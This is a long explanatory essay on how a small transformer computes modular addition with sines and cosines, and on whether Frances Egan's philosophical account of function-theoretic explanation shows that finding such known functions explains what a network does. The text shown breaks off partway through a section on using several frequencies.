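# Known mathematical functions found inside trained neural networks, and whether they explain what the networks do

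## What does it mean to find a known mathematical function inside a trained network?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Programmers write the code that trains a network, but training sets the many numbers that determine how the network responds to any input. Reading those numbers does not reveal how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained network carry out which steps of its computation.

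To find a known function inside a trained network is to show that some part of the network's internal activity varies with the input in the same way, or very nearly, as a function that people had already described for other reasons. The best-known case is a small network that adds numbers on a circle of 113 positions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that the network turns the numbers into rotations and combines them with trigonometric identities. Mathematicians had studied sines, cosines and rotations for centuries. Such cases also interest philosophers, because Frances Egan holds that one can explain a capacity by showing that a system computes a mathematical function understood independently of its use in that system.

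### Inside a trained network

A neural network consists of successive layers of simple units, or neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers another. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The results are the network's activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Inputs arrive as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numerals, and the first step,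 the embedding, gives each token its own vector. The last step produces logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A network that added hours on a 12-hour clock, for example, would have an embedding vector for each of the twelve hours and would produce twelve logits.

The transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models, and the modular addition network is a very small one. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token in the input, and every layer adds something to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer scores each position it can draw on by how well a vector derived from the current token (the query) matches a vector derived from the token at that position (the key). It then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the scores, to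 the current token's vector. For example, a nearby "water" or "mud" can shift the vector for "bank" towards the side of a river. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector out to a larger number of units, apply the non-linear function, and multiply the result back down to the original size. When the network adds two numbers, attention can bring them together at the position where the answer will appear, and the feed-forward layer can then combine them.

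### Lists of pairs and rules

The word "function" has two senses in mathematics, and the difference matters for claims about networks. Most students now learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs with exactly one output for each input. *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* traces this definition to Dirichlet in 1829 and describes it as "forgetting the algorithm". In the older sense, a function is a rule for getting from the input to the output. The logician Alonzo Church compared the two senses in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941). Functions "in extension" are the same whenever they give the same values for the same arguments. One may also count two functions as different because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always give the same result. A function given by its rule rather than its list of pairs has an intensional specification.

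Addition shows the difference between a function and a procedure for computing it. The function is an endless list of entries such as (2, 3) → 5 and (2, 4) → 6. A child who adds 347 and 268 by counting up from 347 takes 268 steps to reach 615. An older child who writes the numbers in columns gets 615 by doing three small sums and carrying a 1 twice. The two procedures give the same answer for every pair of numbers but have almost nothing else in common. They also lead to different mistakes, since a slip in counting gives 614 or 616, whereas forgetting to carry gives 505. An observer could easily tell the two children apart from their working or their mistakes, but not from their correct answers alone.

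A third child has memorized the answers. Memorization cannot cover every possible sum, but it can cover a finite set. Beckmann and Queloz recall the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Correct answers on training examples are therefore weak evidence that a network follows any general rule, while correct answers on new sums are much better evidence, since a table has no entries for them. To find out which rule the network follows, researchers still have to examine how it computes its answers.

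### Arithmetic that wraps around

Modular addition is a convenient place to look, because the whole list of pairs is short. It is the addition that people do on clocks. Two hours after eleven o'clock it is one o'clock, and five hours after nine it is two: the ordinary sum is 14, and on passing 12 one starts again. The number at which counting starts again is the modulus, usually written p, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by p. Modulo 5, the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and this is the entire function:

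| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row of a modular addition table is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the leftmost number moved to the right end. Nanda and colleagues used 113 as the modulus, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the table's 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and kept the rest for testing.

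If a network is trained on modular addition, a researcher can run it on every possible input and prove that its list of inputs and outputs matches that function. This isn't a discovery, because the network was trained to produce that match. The case became famous because of other known functions, the sines and cosines that the network uses to compute the answer, which are part of its rule for getting from inputs to outputs.

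### Waves over p points

The Fourier transform, the method that revealed those sines and cosines, is two centuries old. While studying how heat spreads through metal, Joseph Fourier argued that a function can be broken down into simple waves and recovered by adding them together. Quanta Magazine's *What Is the Fourier Transform?* (2025) recounts that when he presented the idea in Paris in 1807, Lagrange reportedly called it "nothing short of impossible". Fourier was broadly right. The discrete Fourier transform applies his idea to a finite list of numbers. MIT News' *Explained* series describes it as representing any run of consecutive values, whether 8 or 1,000, as a weighted sum of the same number of frequencies, meaning that some frequencies count for more than others.

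Suppose that there is one value f(x) for each of the points x = 0, 1, …, p − 1, and that p is odd. Then

f(x) = a₀ + Σ [aₖ cos(2πkx/p) + bₖ sin(2πkx/p)],

where the sum runs over the frequencies k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2. A wave of frequency k completes k full cycles over the p points. Higher frequencies add nothing new, because at whole-number points the cosine of frequency p − k has the same values as the cosine of frequency k, and the sine differs only in sign. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, each with two weights, and one constant. That makes 113 numbers in place of the original 113, so that the transform neither loses nor adds information. It only rewrites the list.

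To find the weight of a wave in a list of numbers, one multiplies the list by the wave point by point and adds up the products, which accumulate if the wave is present and cancel if it is absent. With p = 5, multiplying the list 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 by the cosine of frequency 1 gives 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65, 0.10. These sum to 2.5, and the standard scaling factor of 2/p turns this into a weight of 1. The cosine of frequency 2 has the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, so the products are 1 and four copies of −0.25, which sum to zero. This list is a single pure wave. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 needs a constant of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4 on both cosines, so it is more complicated in terms of waves, although it looks simpler.

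This makes the transform useful for studying a network. A researcher can take any internal quantity that depends on an input number, such as one coordinate of the embedding, list its value for each of the p inputs, and transform the list. The transform of an arbitrary list will generally have weight on all the frequencies. If nearly all the weight falls on a few of them, there is a pattern to explain. A natural guess is that the network uses these waves for modular arithmetic, since a wave that fits a whole number of cycles into p points returns to its starting value after p steps, just as counting modulo p does. This is still a guess, because the researcher applied the transform, and a pattern in the result does not yet show that later layers use it.

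### Holding the weights without understanding

Anyone who has a network's weights and the design of its layers already knows the function it computes in both of Church's senses. They can work out the output for any input to any precision, and they have a rule for doing so, because the weights and design specify every multiplication and addition in order. Yet hardly anyone in that position would claim to understand the network.

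Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that the code that defines and trains an image classifier fits on a few computer screens and that students learn to understand it. After training, researchers can inspect every weight, elementary operation and activation, but beyond pointing to these, they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. An earlier paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), makes the same point by imagining that neuroscientists could measure every connection and every neuron in a circuit. It observes that this is already possible for artificial networks, yet we still lack a meaningful understanding of them and an agreed test for having one.

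Understanding must therefore require something other than more information about the network. Lillicrap and Kording think it requires a compact description, at least so far. Noughts and crosses, their example, has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although some networks play it well. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" that could describe a trained network so briefly that people could write the network directly, without any training. In the meantime, they propose studying how networks learn, since the learning rules are already short.

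Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that one could in principle write out a language model as a single "giant composite function", but that this would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. They call it a fallacy to treat such a re-description, for instance that a model multiplies matrices, as if it settled what is going on inside. In their view, an explanation has to identify the parts that cause the behavior, which researchers find by changing parts and observing the effect. Even a very short description could fail that test if it matched the network's outputs but corresponded to nothing inside the network.

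A complete list of a layer's inputs and outputs does little to explain how the layer works either. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses earlier work that described a feed-forward layer by running through every possible input. It argues that this is impractical for larger inputs and gives little insight even where it is practical.

Recognizing a known function seems to supply some of what is lacking. If a researcher records one activation in a clock-adding network for each of the twelve hours and finds that the values lie on a cosine wave, a height and a frequency can replace twelve unrelated numbers. This is the brevity that Lillicrap and Kording ask for. The researcher can also use existing theorems about cosines, which would not be available for an equally short but unfamiliar formula. These theorems show that the wave repeats after a full turn, so a computation based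 on it needs no separate step for passing twelve, and that certain products of waves are equivalent to adding angles. The researcher can then predict what another part of the network would have to compute to use the wave, and check whether it does.

Recognizing a known function inside a network may not explain what the network does. A cosine is a mathematical description, and so is the giant composite function that Millière and Buckner dismiss. If the composite function explains nothing, we need an argument that the cosine does. That argument might rest on the cosine's brevity, on the theorems, on evidence that the network's answers depend on the cosine, or on some connection between the function and the network's task. Egan's account is the most developed attempt to say which of these are needed when a function is used to explain a capacity.

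The other doubt is how often networks contain a function we could recognize. A single-layer network trained on a task from elementary number theory is about as favourable a case as one could devise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin calls modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything that present-day networks do. If known functions turn up only in tasks like this, a standard of explanation that depends on them will be of little use for language models, however well it suits the small transformer.

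## What does Frances Egan require of a computational explanation?

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, developed her account of explanation for theories of the brain. She asks what scientists have explained when they propose that part of the brain computes a mathematical function. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a strategy that she finds throughout computational cognitive science. A scientist picks out something that an animal does well, such as seeing the edges of objects, and proposes that a mechanism in the animal computes a well-defined mathematical function. The scientist then shows how computing that function in the animal's normal surroundings amounts to doing the thing well. Egan calls this function-theoretic explanation. Its general form is that a system achieves a capacity x by computing a mathematical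 function y in its normal environment z.

### Edges, eyes and hands

David Marr's theory of early vision (1982) is her main example. The retina supplies a light intensity, I, for each point of the image, and the edges of objects tend to lie where the intensity changes abruptly. Marr proposed that early vision computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, ∇²(G ∗ I). G is a bell-shaped set of weights, and G ∗ I replaces the intensity at each point with a weighted average of the intensities at and around it. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how quickly the slope of the averaged intensity changes at each point.

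Suppose a row of six points has intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Giving each point a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter smooths the row to 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. In one dimension, the Laplacian adds the values of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. Applied to the smoothed row, it gives 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. The sign flips between the third and fourth points, where the light changes. Marr took such sign changes to mark discontinuities in the image. The smoothing is meant to stop stray speckles from producing their own sign changes.

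The second example is how the eyes stay still. Eyes move in rapid jumps, and between jumps people can hold them at any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so they cannot be relying on sight. Sebastian Seung's explanation, from the late 1990s, is that a network in the brainstem receives brief pulses that signal eye velocity and adds each one to a running total, which gives the current eye position. If the eyes point 5 degrees to the right and two pulses arrive, worth 10 degrees right and 4 degrees left, the total becomes 11 degrees right and stays there until the next pulse. Adding up velocities to get a position is integration, as in calculus. A second network uses the total to set the tension of the eye muscles.

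Reaching for a cup involves simpler mathematics. In 2005, Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise proposed that the motor system subtracts the vector for the hand's position from the vector for the target's position. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup is at (35, 30), measured in centimetres across and forwards, the difference is (25, 10), so the hand has to move 25 centimetres across and 10 forwards.

None of these functions is specific to seeing or moving. The same subtraction gives the displacement between two ships, and an integrator could track the amount of water in a tank. Egan regards this generality as a main source of the explanations' value, because it lets scientists apply what they already know about the mathematics to the brain.

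### Five conditions

Egan does not number her requirements. One can draw five from the 2017 chapter and from a second one, *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), though the order and the numbers are not hers:

1. People understand the function independently of its use in explaining this system.
2. The explanation specifies the function intensionally, by a rule, and so predicts outputs beyond the observed data.
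3. The system computes the function, as opposed to merely behaving in a way that the function describes.
4. An ecological component, made up of general facts about the system's normal environment, shows why computing the function there amounts to exercising the capacity.
5. The account supports talk of correct and mistaken computation.

Already understanding the function helps people explain a circuit. Someone who notices that each output of an unfamiliar circuit is the running total of its inputs can say, in Egan's words, "it's an integrator!", and make sense of the recordings together. That person will usually also know several algorithms for integration and can test each as a hypothesis about the circuit. Egan includes this prior understanding in her definition of the strategy, but elsewhere she says only that the functions are "typically" well understood, and she allows for models whose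 function has no familiar name.

Condition 2 concerns prediction. The rule "add each pulse to the total" gives an answer even for sequences of pulses that nobody has recorded. How much the rule must reveal about how the system works is less clear. Egan treats a function as a mapping from arguments to values, and she lists the algorithm among the things a fully specified theory adds to it. But she also writes that theorists typically specify the function by giving an algorithm, which they intend as a claim about how the system really works. The two passages are consistent if any rule that fixes the mapping satisfies condition 2. The claim that the system follows that particular procedure would then need separate evidence.

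Egan uses the planets to explain the difference between computing a function and being describable by one. An astronomer can use Kepler's laws to calculate where Mars will be next month, but Mars does not calculate anything. A pocket calculator does compute addition, because its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that whenever it enters the states mapped to 53 and 47, they cause it to enter the state mapped to 100, and likewise for a great many other pairs.

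This mapping alone does not exclude the planets. One could map the earlier and later states of Mars to the arguments and values of an equation of motion, and the earlier states do cause the later ones. Egan excludes the planets because, she says, the solar system has no cognitive capacity that a mathematical competence would help to explain. To meet condition 3, then, a system must have a causal organization that matches the function over a wide range of inputs, and it must succeed at something because of that organization. She acknowledges that the distinction would collapse if every physical system computed every function, as Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, and she refers readers to other work for an answer to them.

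The ecological component is easiest to see in vision. When sharp changes in intensity occur at the same place at several scales of smoothing, they usually correspond to a physical change, such as one in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. Without that regularity, the same mechanism could compute the same function without helping the animal see. Egan's other case is Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how people see the shape of moving objects. The proposed mechanism takes three views of four points that do not lie in one plane and computes the only rigid arrangement that fits them. It recovers the true shape because most things keep their shape as they move. This fact explains the pattern of successes and failures, even though scientists know very little about the neurons involved. For reaching, a comparable fact would be that cups mostly stay put while a hand reaches for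 them.

Condition 5 is about mistakes. A purely physical description of a circuit records which states followed which, and none of these events is wrong in itself. Once a mapping assigns numbers to the states, an adding device that gives 9 for 5 and 3 has made an error. Egan's example is a drunk person whose hand overshoots a cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference vector. A muscle spasm could also make the hand overshoot, even if the calculation was correct.

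A system can also fail at its task without miscalculating. In poor light, a person may mistake a shadow for an edge, and people misjudge the shape of an Ames room, which is built to distort what a viewer sees. Egan says the visual mechanism still computes its usual function in such cases. The environment has changed, so these errors bear on condition 4, while a drunken miscalculation bears on condition 5.

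### Explanatory without being complete

An account can meet these conditions and still leave out most of what goes on inside the system. Egan compares it to the explanation of a forest fire. We can explain the fire by saying that someone started it deliberately, although a complete explanation would also include the chemistry of the materials and the wind. How much detail we need depends on what we want to know.

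For Egan, a complete account of a capacity has to specify the function, the ecological component, the algorithms that compute the function, the structures those algorithms maintain and the processes that operate on the structures. It also has to say how physical parts realize all this. In the reaching example, vector subtraction leaves open whether the motor system handles the sideways and forward components separately or works with a distance and an angle. Someone who wants to repair the system needs to know which, though someone who wants to know why a drunk person misses the cup may not. Egan insists that nobody can fully explain cognition without understanding the neural mechanisms, but she claims that the function and the facts about the environment already explain something before the rest is known.

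Egan relates this to Marr's division of a theory into three levels. The function belongs to his top, computational level, the procedure to the algorithmic level, and the neurons to the implementation level. Egan notes that the top level mainly describes what the device does. It also begins to explain how, since it includes the claim that the animal detects edges by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

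### Two kinds of content

Scientists often say that a state inside the brain represents something, and philosophers call what it represents its content. Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. In the earlier example, one can read the motor system's resulting state as the vector (25, 10) or as the cup's position relative to the hand. The vector is the state's mathematical content, and the cup's position is its cognitive content.

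Egan holds that only mathematical content is essential to a computational theory. Saying that a mechanism computes vector subtraction already interprets its inputs as vectors and its output as their difference. If it computed another function, it would be a different computational mechanism. Cognitive content can change while the mechanism stays the same. If the device that finds edges in images were connected differently in the animal, it might serve another sense, and the same states would then represent something else. In an environment where the computation didn't help the animal, those states might have no cognitive content at all.

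Marr's theory includes an internal structure named EDGE. Egan points out that he could have named it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" without changing the theory. The name is shorthand for what the ecological component already states, that the structure normally occurs when there is an edge in the scene. Egan calls this an intentional gloss, meaning an informal description of what the structure is about. The gloss is useful because we describe seeing in terms of things like edges before we have any theory, so it connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain.

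Egan also argues from the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The same state in the frog's brain occurs with flies, frog food and small dark moving things, and philosophers who look for a single natural relation to settle which of them it represents have not agreed. Egan thinks the answer depends on the question the scientist is asking. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its habitat, while "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works. She argues that a choice cannot be part of the theory of the frog if it depends on the scientist's purposes.

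It is unclear whether mathematical content deserves to be called content any more than the gloss does. In slides for a 2018 talk, Egan writes that a computational theory takes a system's states to "literally represent" arguments and values. Her later wording is weaker. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she writes that there is little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors, since reading them that way follows from saying which function the mechanism computes. According to Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, the book compares the mapping to measurement. A scale that assigns the number seven to a mass of seven grams captures something real about the mass, but the mass has no meaningful relation to the number. Orlandi wonders whether what remains is content at all.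 This may not matter much for Egan's purposes, because the mapping still describes how the system's states cause one another.

Shagrir raises a more serious difficulty in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* by asking whether the mapping fixes a single function. One example is an electrical gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high stands for "true", and AND if low does, since its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir connects the gate to pressure sensors on a robot arm. The OR reading explains how the arm moves if the sensors are wired so that a high voltage signals pressure, and the AND reading explains it if a low voltage does. The gate is the same in both cases, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir suggests that this is what the voltages represent, which is the cognitive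 content that Egan wanted to leave out of the theory.

Egan could answer that causal facts about what the sensors respond to decide the matter. Shagrir mentions other philosophers who settle such cases by appeal to the environment. The causal answer would keep cognitive content out of the theory, but the description of the function would then be less independent of the environment than Egan says it is. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues more generally that in some parts of the field representational content is explanatory and not just a convenience.

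### Must the variables match parts of the mechanism?

The most persistent opposition has come from philosophers who hold that explaining a capacity means revealing the mechanism that produces it. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, argues that computational models explain a phenomenon to the extent that they describe the mechanism responsible for it, and that a model may describe or predict a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. Kaplan and Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) makes the same demand of mathematical models in general, requiring a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism. In Kaplan's version, the variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organizational features, and the mathematical dependencies between variables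 must correspond to causal relations between components. According to Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver also think a model explains better as it includes more of the relevant detail.

Egan answers Kaplan with the eye-position integrator. In Seung's model every unit connects to every other, and any unit can receive a pulse from outside. Only the state of the whole network stands for a particular eye position; no unit or smaller group of units does. That state is like a marble resting on the floor of a long, level valley. A pulse knocks the marble up the side, and it rolls back down to a new resting place, which corresponds to the new eye position. The whole network is not one of its own components, so no component corresponds to the variable "eye position", and the model fails Kaplan's test even though scientists have a detailed account of how such a network operates.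 If Kaplan relaxed the test to accept any activity of the whole network, it would require only that some physical system realize the function, a requirement Egan already accepts.

The disagreement is narrower than it first looks because, Egan reports, Kaplan told her that only some of a model's variables need to correspond to components, so explanations can be partial. The integrator might meet this requirement, since its incoming pulses at least arrive at particular units. But Egan also worries about how far the requirement extends to lower levels of detail. David Zipser and Richard Andersen's 1988 neural network has some input nodes for the direction of the eyes, others for where a target falls on the retina, and output nodes for where the target is relative to the body. Kaplan does not count it as a true explanation, partly because it is hard to match the model's inner units with real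 neurons. If that difficulty disqualifies the network, it would seem to disqualify vector subtraction too, since theorists use networks like this one to show how the brain could compute the locations involved.

Mechanists also object that a function-theoretic model describes only how a system might produce its behaviour. Egan replies that the theorist is claiming the system actually works that way. Evidence about the algorithm and the neurons would make the claim more credible, but it would not be what makes the model explanatory. The reply seems right about the integrator, where insisting on separate components would rule out a good explanation. It helps less when someone has only behavioural data and must choose between two functions that agree on every input tested so far. The mechanists' advice to look inside the system is sound in that case, even if one rejects their definition of explanation.

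Another objection is that things that compute the same function may have nothing interesting in common. Colin Klein gives the example of brittleness. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but we learn almost nothing about glass by studying how tempering makes steel less brittle. Egan grants that we learn little about neurons from a calculator's circuits. But things that add share that behaviour, whatever they are made of. They all give 12 for 7 and 5, and they agree on a vast range of other inputs.

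Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) defends explanation without mechanisms on separate grounds in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*. Brains seem to apply certain standard operations in many different places, using different biological machinery, so she thinks examining the machinery contributes little to explaining them. She argues that neuroscientists often explain such an operation by showing that it encodes information efficiently, much as a biologist explains a trait by showing that it is optimal. *Pluralistic Mechanism* replies that such explanations are still at least partly mechanistic, and that any phenomenon with an explanation also has a purely mechanistic one.

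### Can a physical system literally compute an ideal function?

Michael Kirchhoff objects to condition 3 in his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. His *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* on the Brains Blog lists the idealizations in the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The formula treats incoming light as continuous and free of noise, its blending step is defined over an infinite domain, and its Laplacian assumes infinite precision. Neurons have none of these properties. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero, without believing that those forces are really absent. Kirchhoff thinks neuroscientists should likewise treat the Laplacian as a useful model that is not literally true of the brain.

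In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan accepts that the description is an idealization. She says that it is approximately true and open to revision, but can still be a literal claim about how the system's states cause one another. She also thinks Kirchhoff's argument proves too much, because laptops are noisy physical systems too, and by the same reasoning they would not compute either. Maley raises a similar worry in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff denies that he is committed to anything so strong, though his *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* does deny that a computer can compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian in the exact mathematical sense.

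In the comments under his reply, the argument shifts from noise to interpretation. Kirchhoff objects that a system might be interpretable as adding without actually adding. Egan asks what more a physical system could need in order to add, beyond a causal organization that one can map to addition over enough inputs. Kirchhoff doesn't name a further requirement, but he is right that some interpretations are correct and others are not, and that a theory of computing should explain why.

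The idealization charge is stronger against some functions than others. A logic gate with two inputs has only four cases to get right, so its function involves nothing infinite or continuous. Noise may occasionally make the gate fail, but condition 5 already allows for that by treating a failure as a mistake in computing the function. The charge is stronger against the Laplacian, because a mechanism with finitely many cells can compute at most a discrete version of it, like the one for six points above. It would be more exact to say that the mechanism computes the discrete version.

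### Finding the states that carry content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question Egan's division between theory and gloss. Egan thinks that vehicles, the physical states that carry content, are real parts or states of the brain, and that their cognitive content belongs to the gloss. But Mace and Roskies point out that nobody can tell from the brain alone which of its countless signals are vehicles. Experimenters look for activity that goes along with something they already care about, such as the start of a cue or a feature of a stimulus. They provisionally take the activity to represent that thing, guess at the computation, and then revise all of these together. They may decide along the way that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes rather than their rate, or a whole population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies argue that if experimenters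 need content to find the vehicles, then content belongs in the theory.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that experimenters have to look for such correlations, and says that the relation between the activity and the stimulus is an essential part of the theory. The stimulus feature and the scientist's explanatory aims help determine which content the scientist will assign, but the feature is not itself content. A vision scientist may begin by supposing that certain cells represent edges, which helps in finding out exactly what makes them respond. The scientist may then reword or drop that description, and the finished theory can do without it.

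This reply explains how researchers can need content to reach an explanation that leaves it out. It leaves some doubt about how cleanly the research and the explanation can be separated, because choosing which correlation matters also depends on what one is trying to explain. When a reader raised this in the comments on her summary of the book, Egan conceded that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic notion, but answered that scientists can describe their target in terms of representation without using representation in the explanation. She keeps the distinction because she thinks a theory of a mechanism should still hold where the gloss does not apply, for instance in surroundings where the structure named EDGE responds to nothing that anyone would call an edge.

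## How does a small transformer trained on modular addition work out its answer?

Research on the modular addition network began by accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. One of them went on holiday and forgot to stop training a network that had already memorized its examples. According to Quanta Magazine, the team later found that the network was giving correct answers to sums it had never seen. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, called this late jump "grokking", a word that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something thoroughly. Their most extreme example is a network trained on half of the division table modulo 97. It got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps, but it showed almost no ability on the other half before step 100,000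 and needed almost a million steps to master it.

Power and colleagues also made a two-dimensional plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers lay on a circle, and joining each number to the one 8 larger traced the circle out. Power and colleagues did not work out what calculation the network used the circle for, but Nanda and colleagues did, by training an even simpler transformer and reverse-engineering it.

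### The network and its training

The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer at the "=". Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. The embedding turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. The vectors then pass through one attention layer with four heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward layer with 512 hidden units then leads to the 113 logits.

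The training set contained 3,830 pairs, 30 per cent of the total, leaving 8,939 for testing. In each of 40,000 epochs, the network went through all the training pairs once, and the training program then adjusted the weights once. The program also applied weight decay, which in Nanda and colleagues' setup shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each adjustment. A weight could therefore stay large only if the training examples kept pushing it away from zero.

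Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. The probabilities are computed from the network's logits. The loss is about 4.73 if the network gives all 113 answers the same probability, and it would be zero if the network always gave the right answer a probability of 1.

The network soon got all the training pairs right with a very small loss, but its test accuracy stayed low and its test loss high for thousands of epochs. After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, measured the published network again and confirmed that at epoch 40,000 it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. Its loss is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical probability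 of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

### Adding by turning

Suppose the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, with a at a/113 of a full turn from the start. Adding b means moving a further b/113 of a turn. A sum that passes 113 goes past the starting point and continues around the circle.

Consecutive numbers can also sit k steps apart on the circle, which puts a at ka/113 of a turn, where k is the frequency. In radians, the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the coordinates of this point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), rather than the angle itself.

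Adding the coordinates of two points does not give the point at the sum of their angles. School trigonometry supplies the correct rule, which multiplies coordinates and then adds or subtracts the products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

(The paper prints the first of these with an "a" where one "b" belongs.) The network now has the coordinates of the point for a + b, but it still has to turn them into a choice among 113 answers. It does this by giving each possible answer c the score

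cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The score is easy for a network to compute because it is a weighted sum of two quantities from earlier layers. The weights in that sum, cos(wc) and sin(wc), are the same for every input, so the output layer can store them.

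The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel and adds the scores. The logit for answer c is therefore approximately

α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + α₂ cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …,

with one term for each frequency and a fixed weight α for each term. Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication. It seems a strange way to add, but as Nanda told Quanta Magazine, "if you're built out of linear algebra, it actually makes a lot of sense".

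### An example with seven numbers

With modulus 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the ordinary sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are one seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, apart on a circle. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with (cosine, sine) coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434).

The identities give the point for the sum:

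cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, two sevenths of a turn, which is the position of the number 2. Each answer's score comes from multiplying these coordinates by the answer's own and adding the two products. Answer 2 scores 0.050 + 0.950 = 1, and answer 3, whose coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434), scores 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623. The table shows the scores of all seven answers at each of the three possible frequencies.

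| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score closest to the right answer, 2, because they are next to it on the circle. At frequency 2 the numbers are in a different order, and 5 and 6 are next to 2. Across the three frequencies, each wrong answer scores 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901 in some order, for a total of −0.5. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, for a total of 3. Its lead over the closest wrong answer is 0.377 with one frequency and 3.5 with all three.

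### Why one frequency is too few for 113 numbers

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest neighbours are 1/113 of a turn apart. At a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't widen this gap. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 56 puts the numbers at 113 different, evenly spaced points, and only their order changes.

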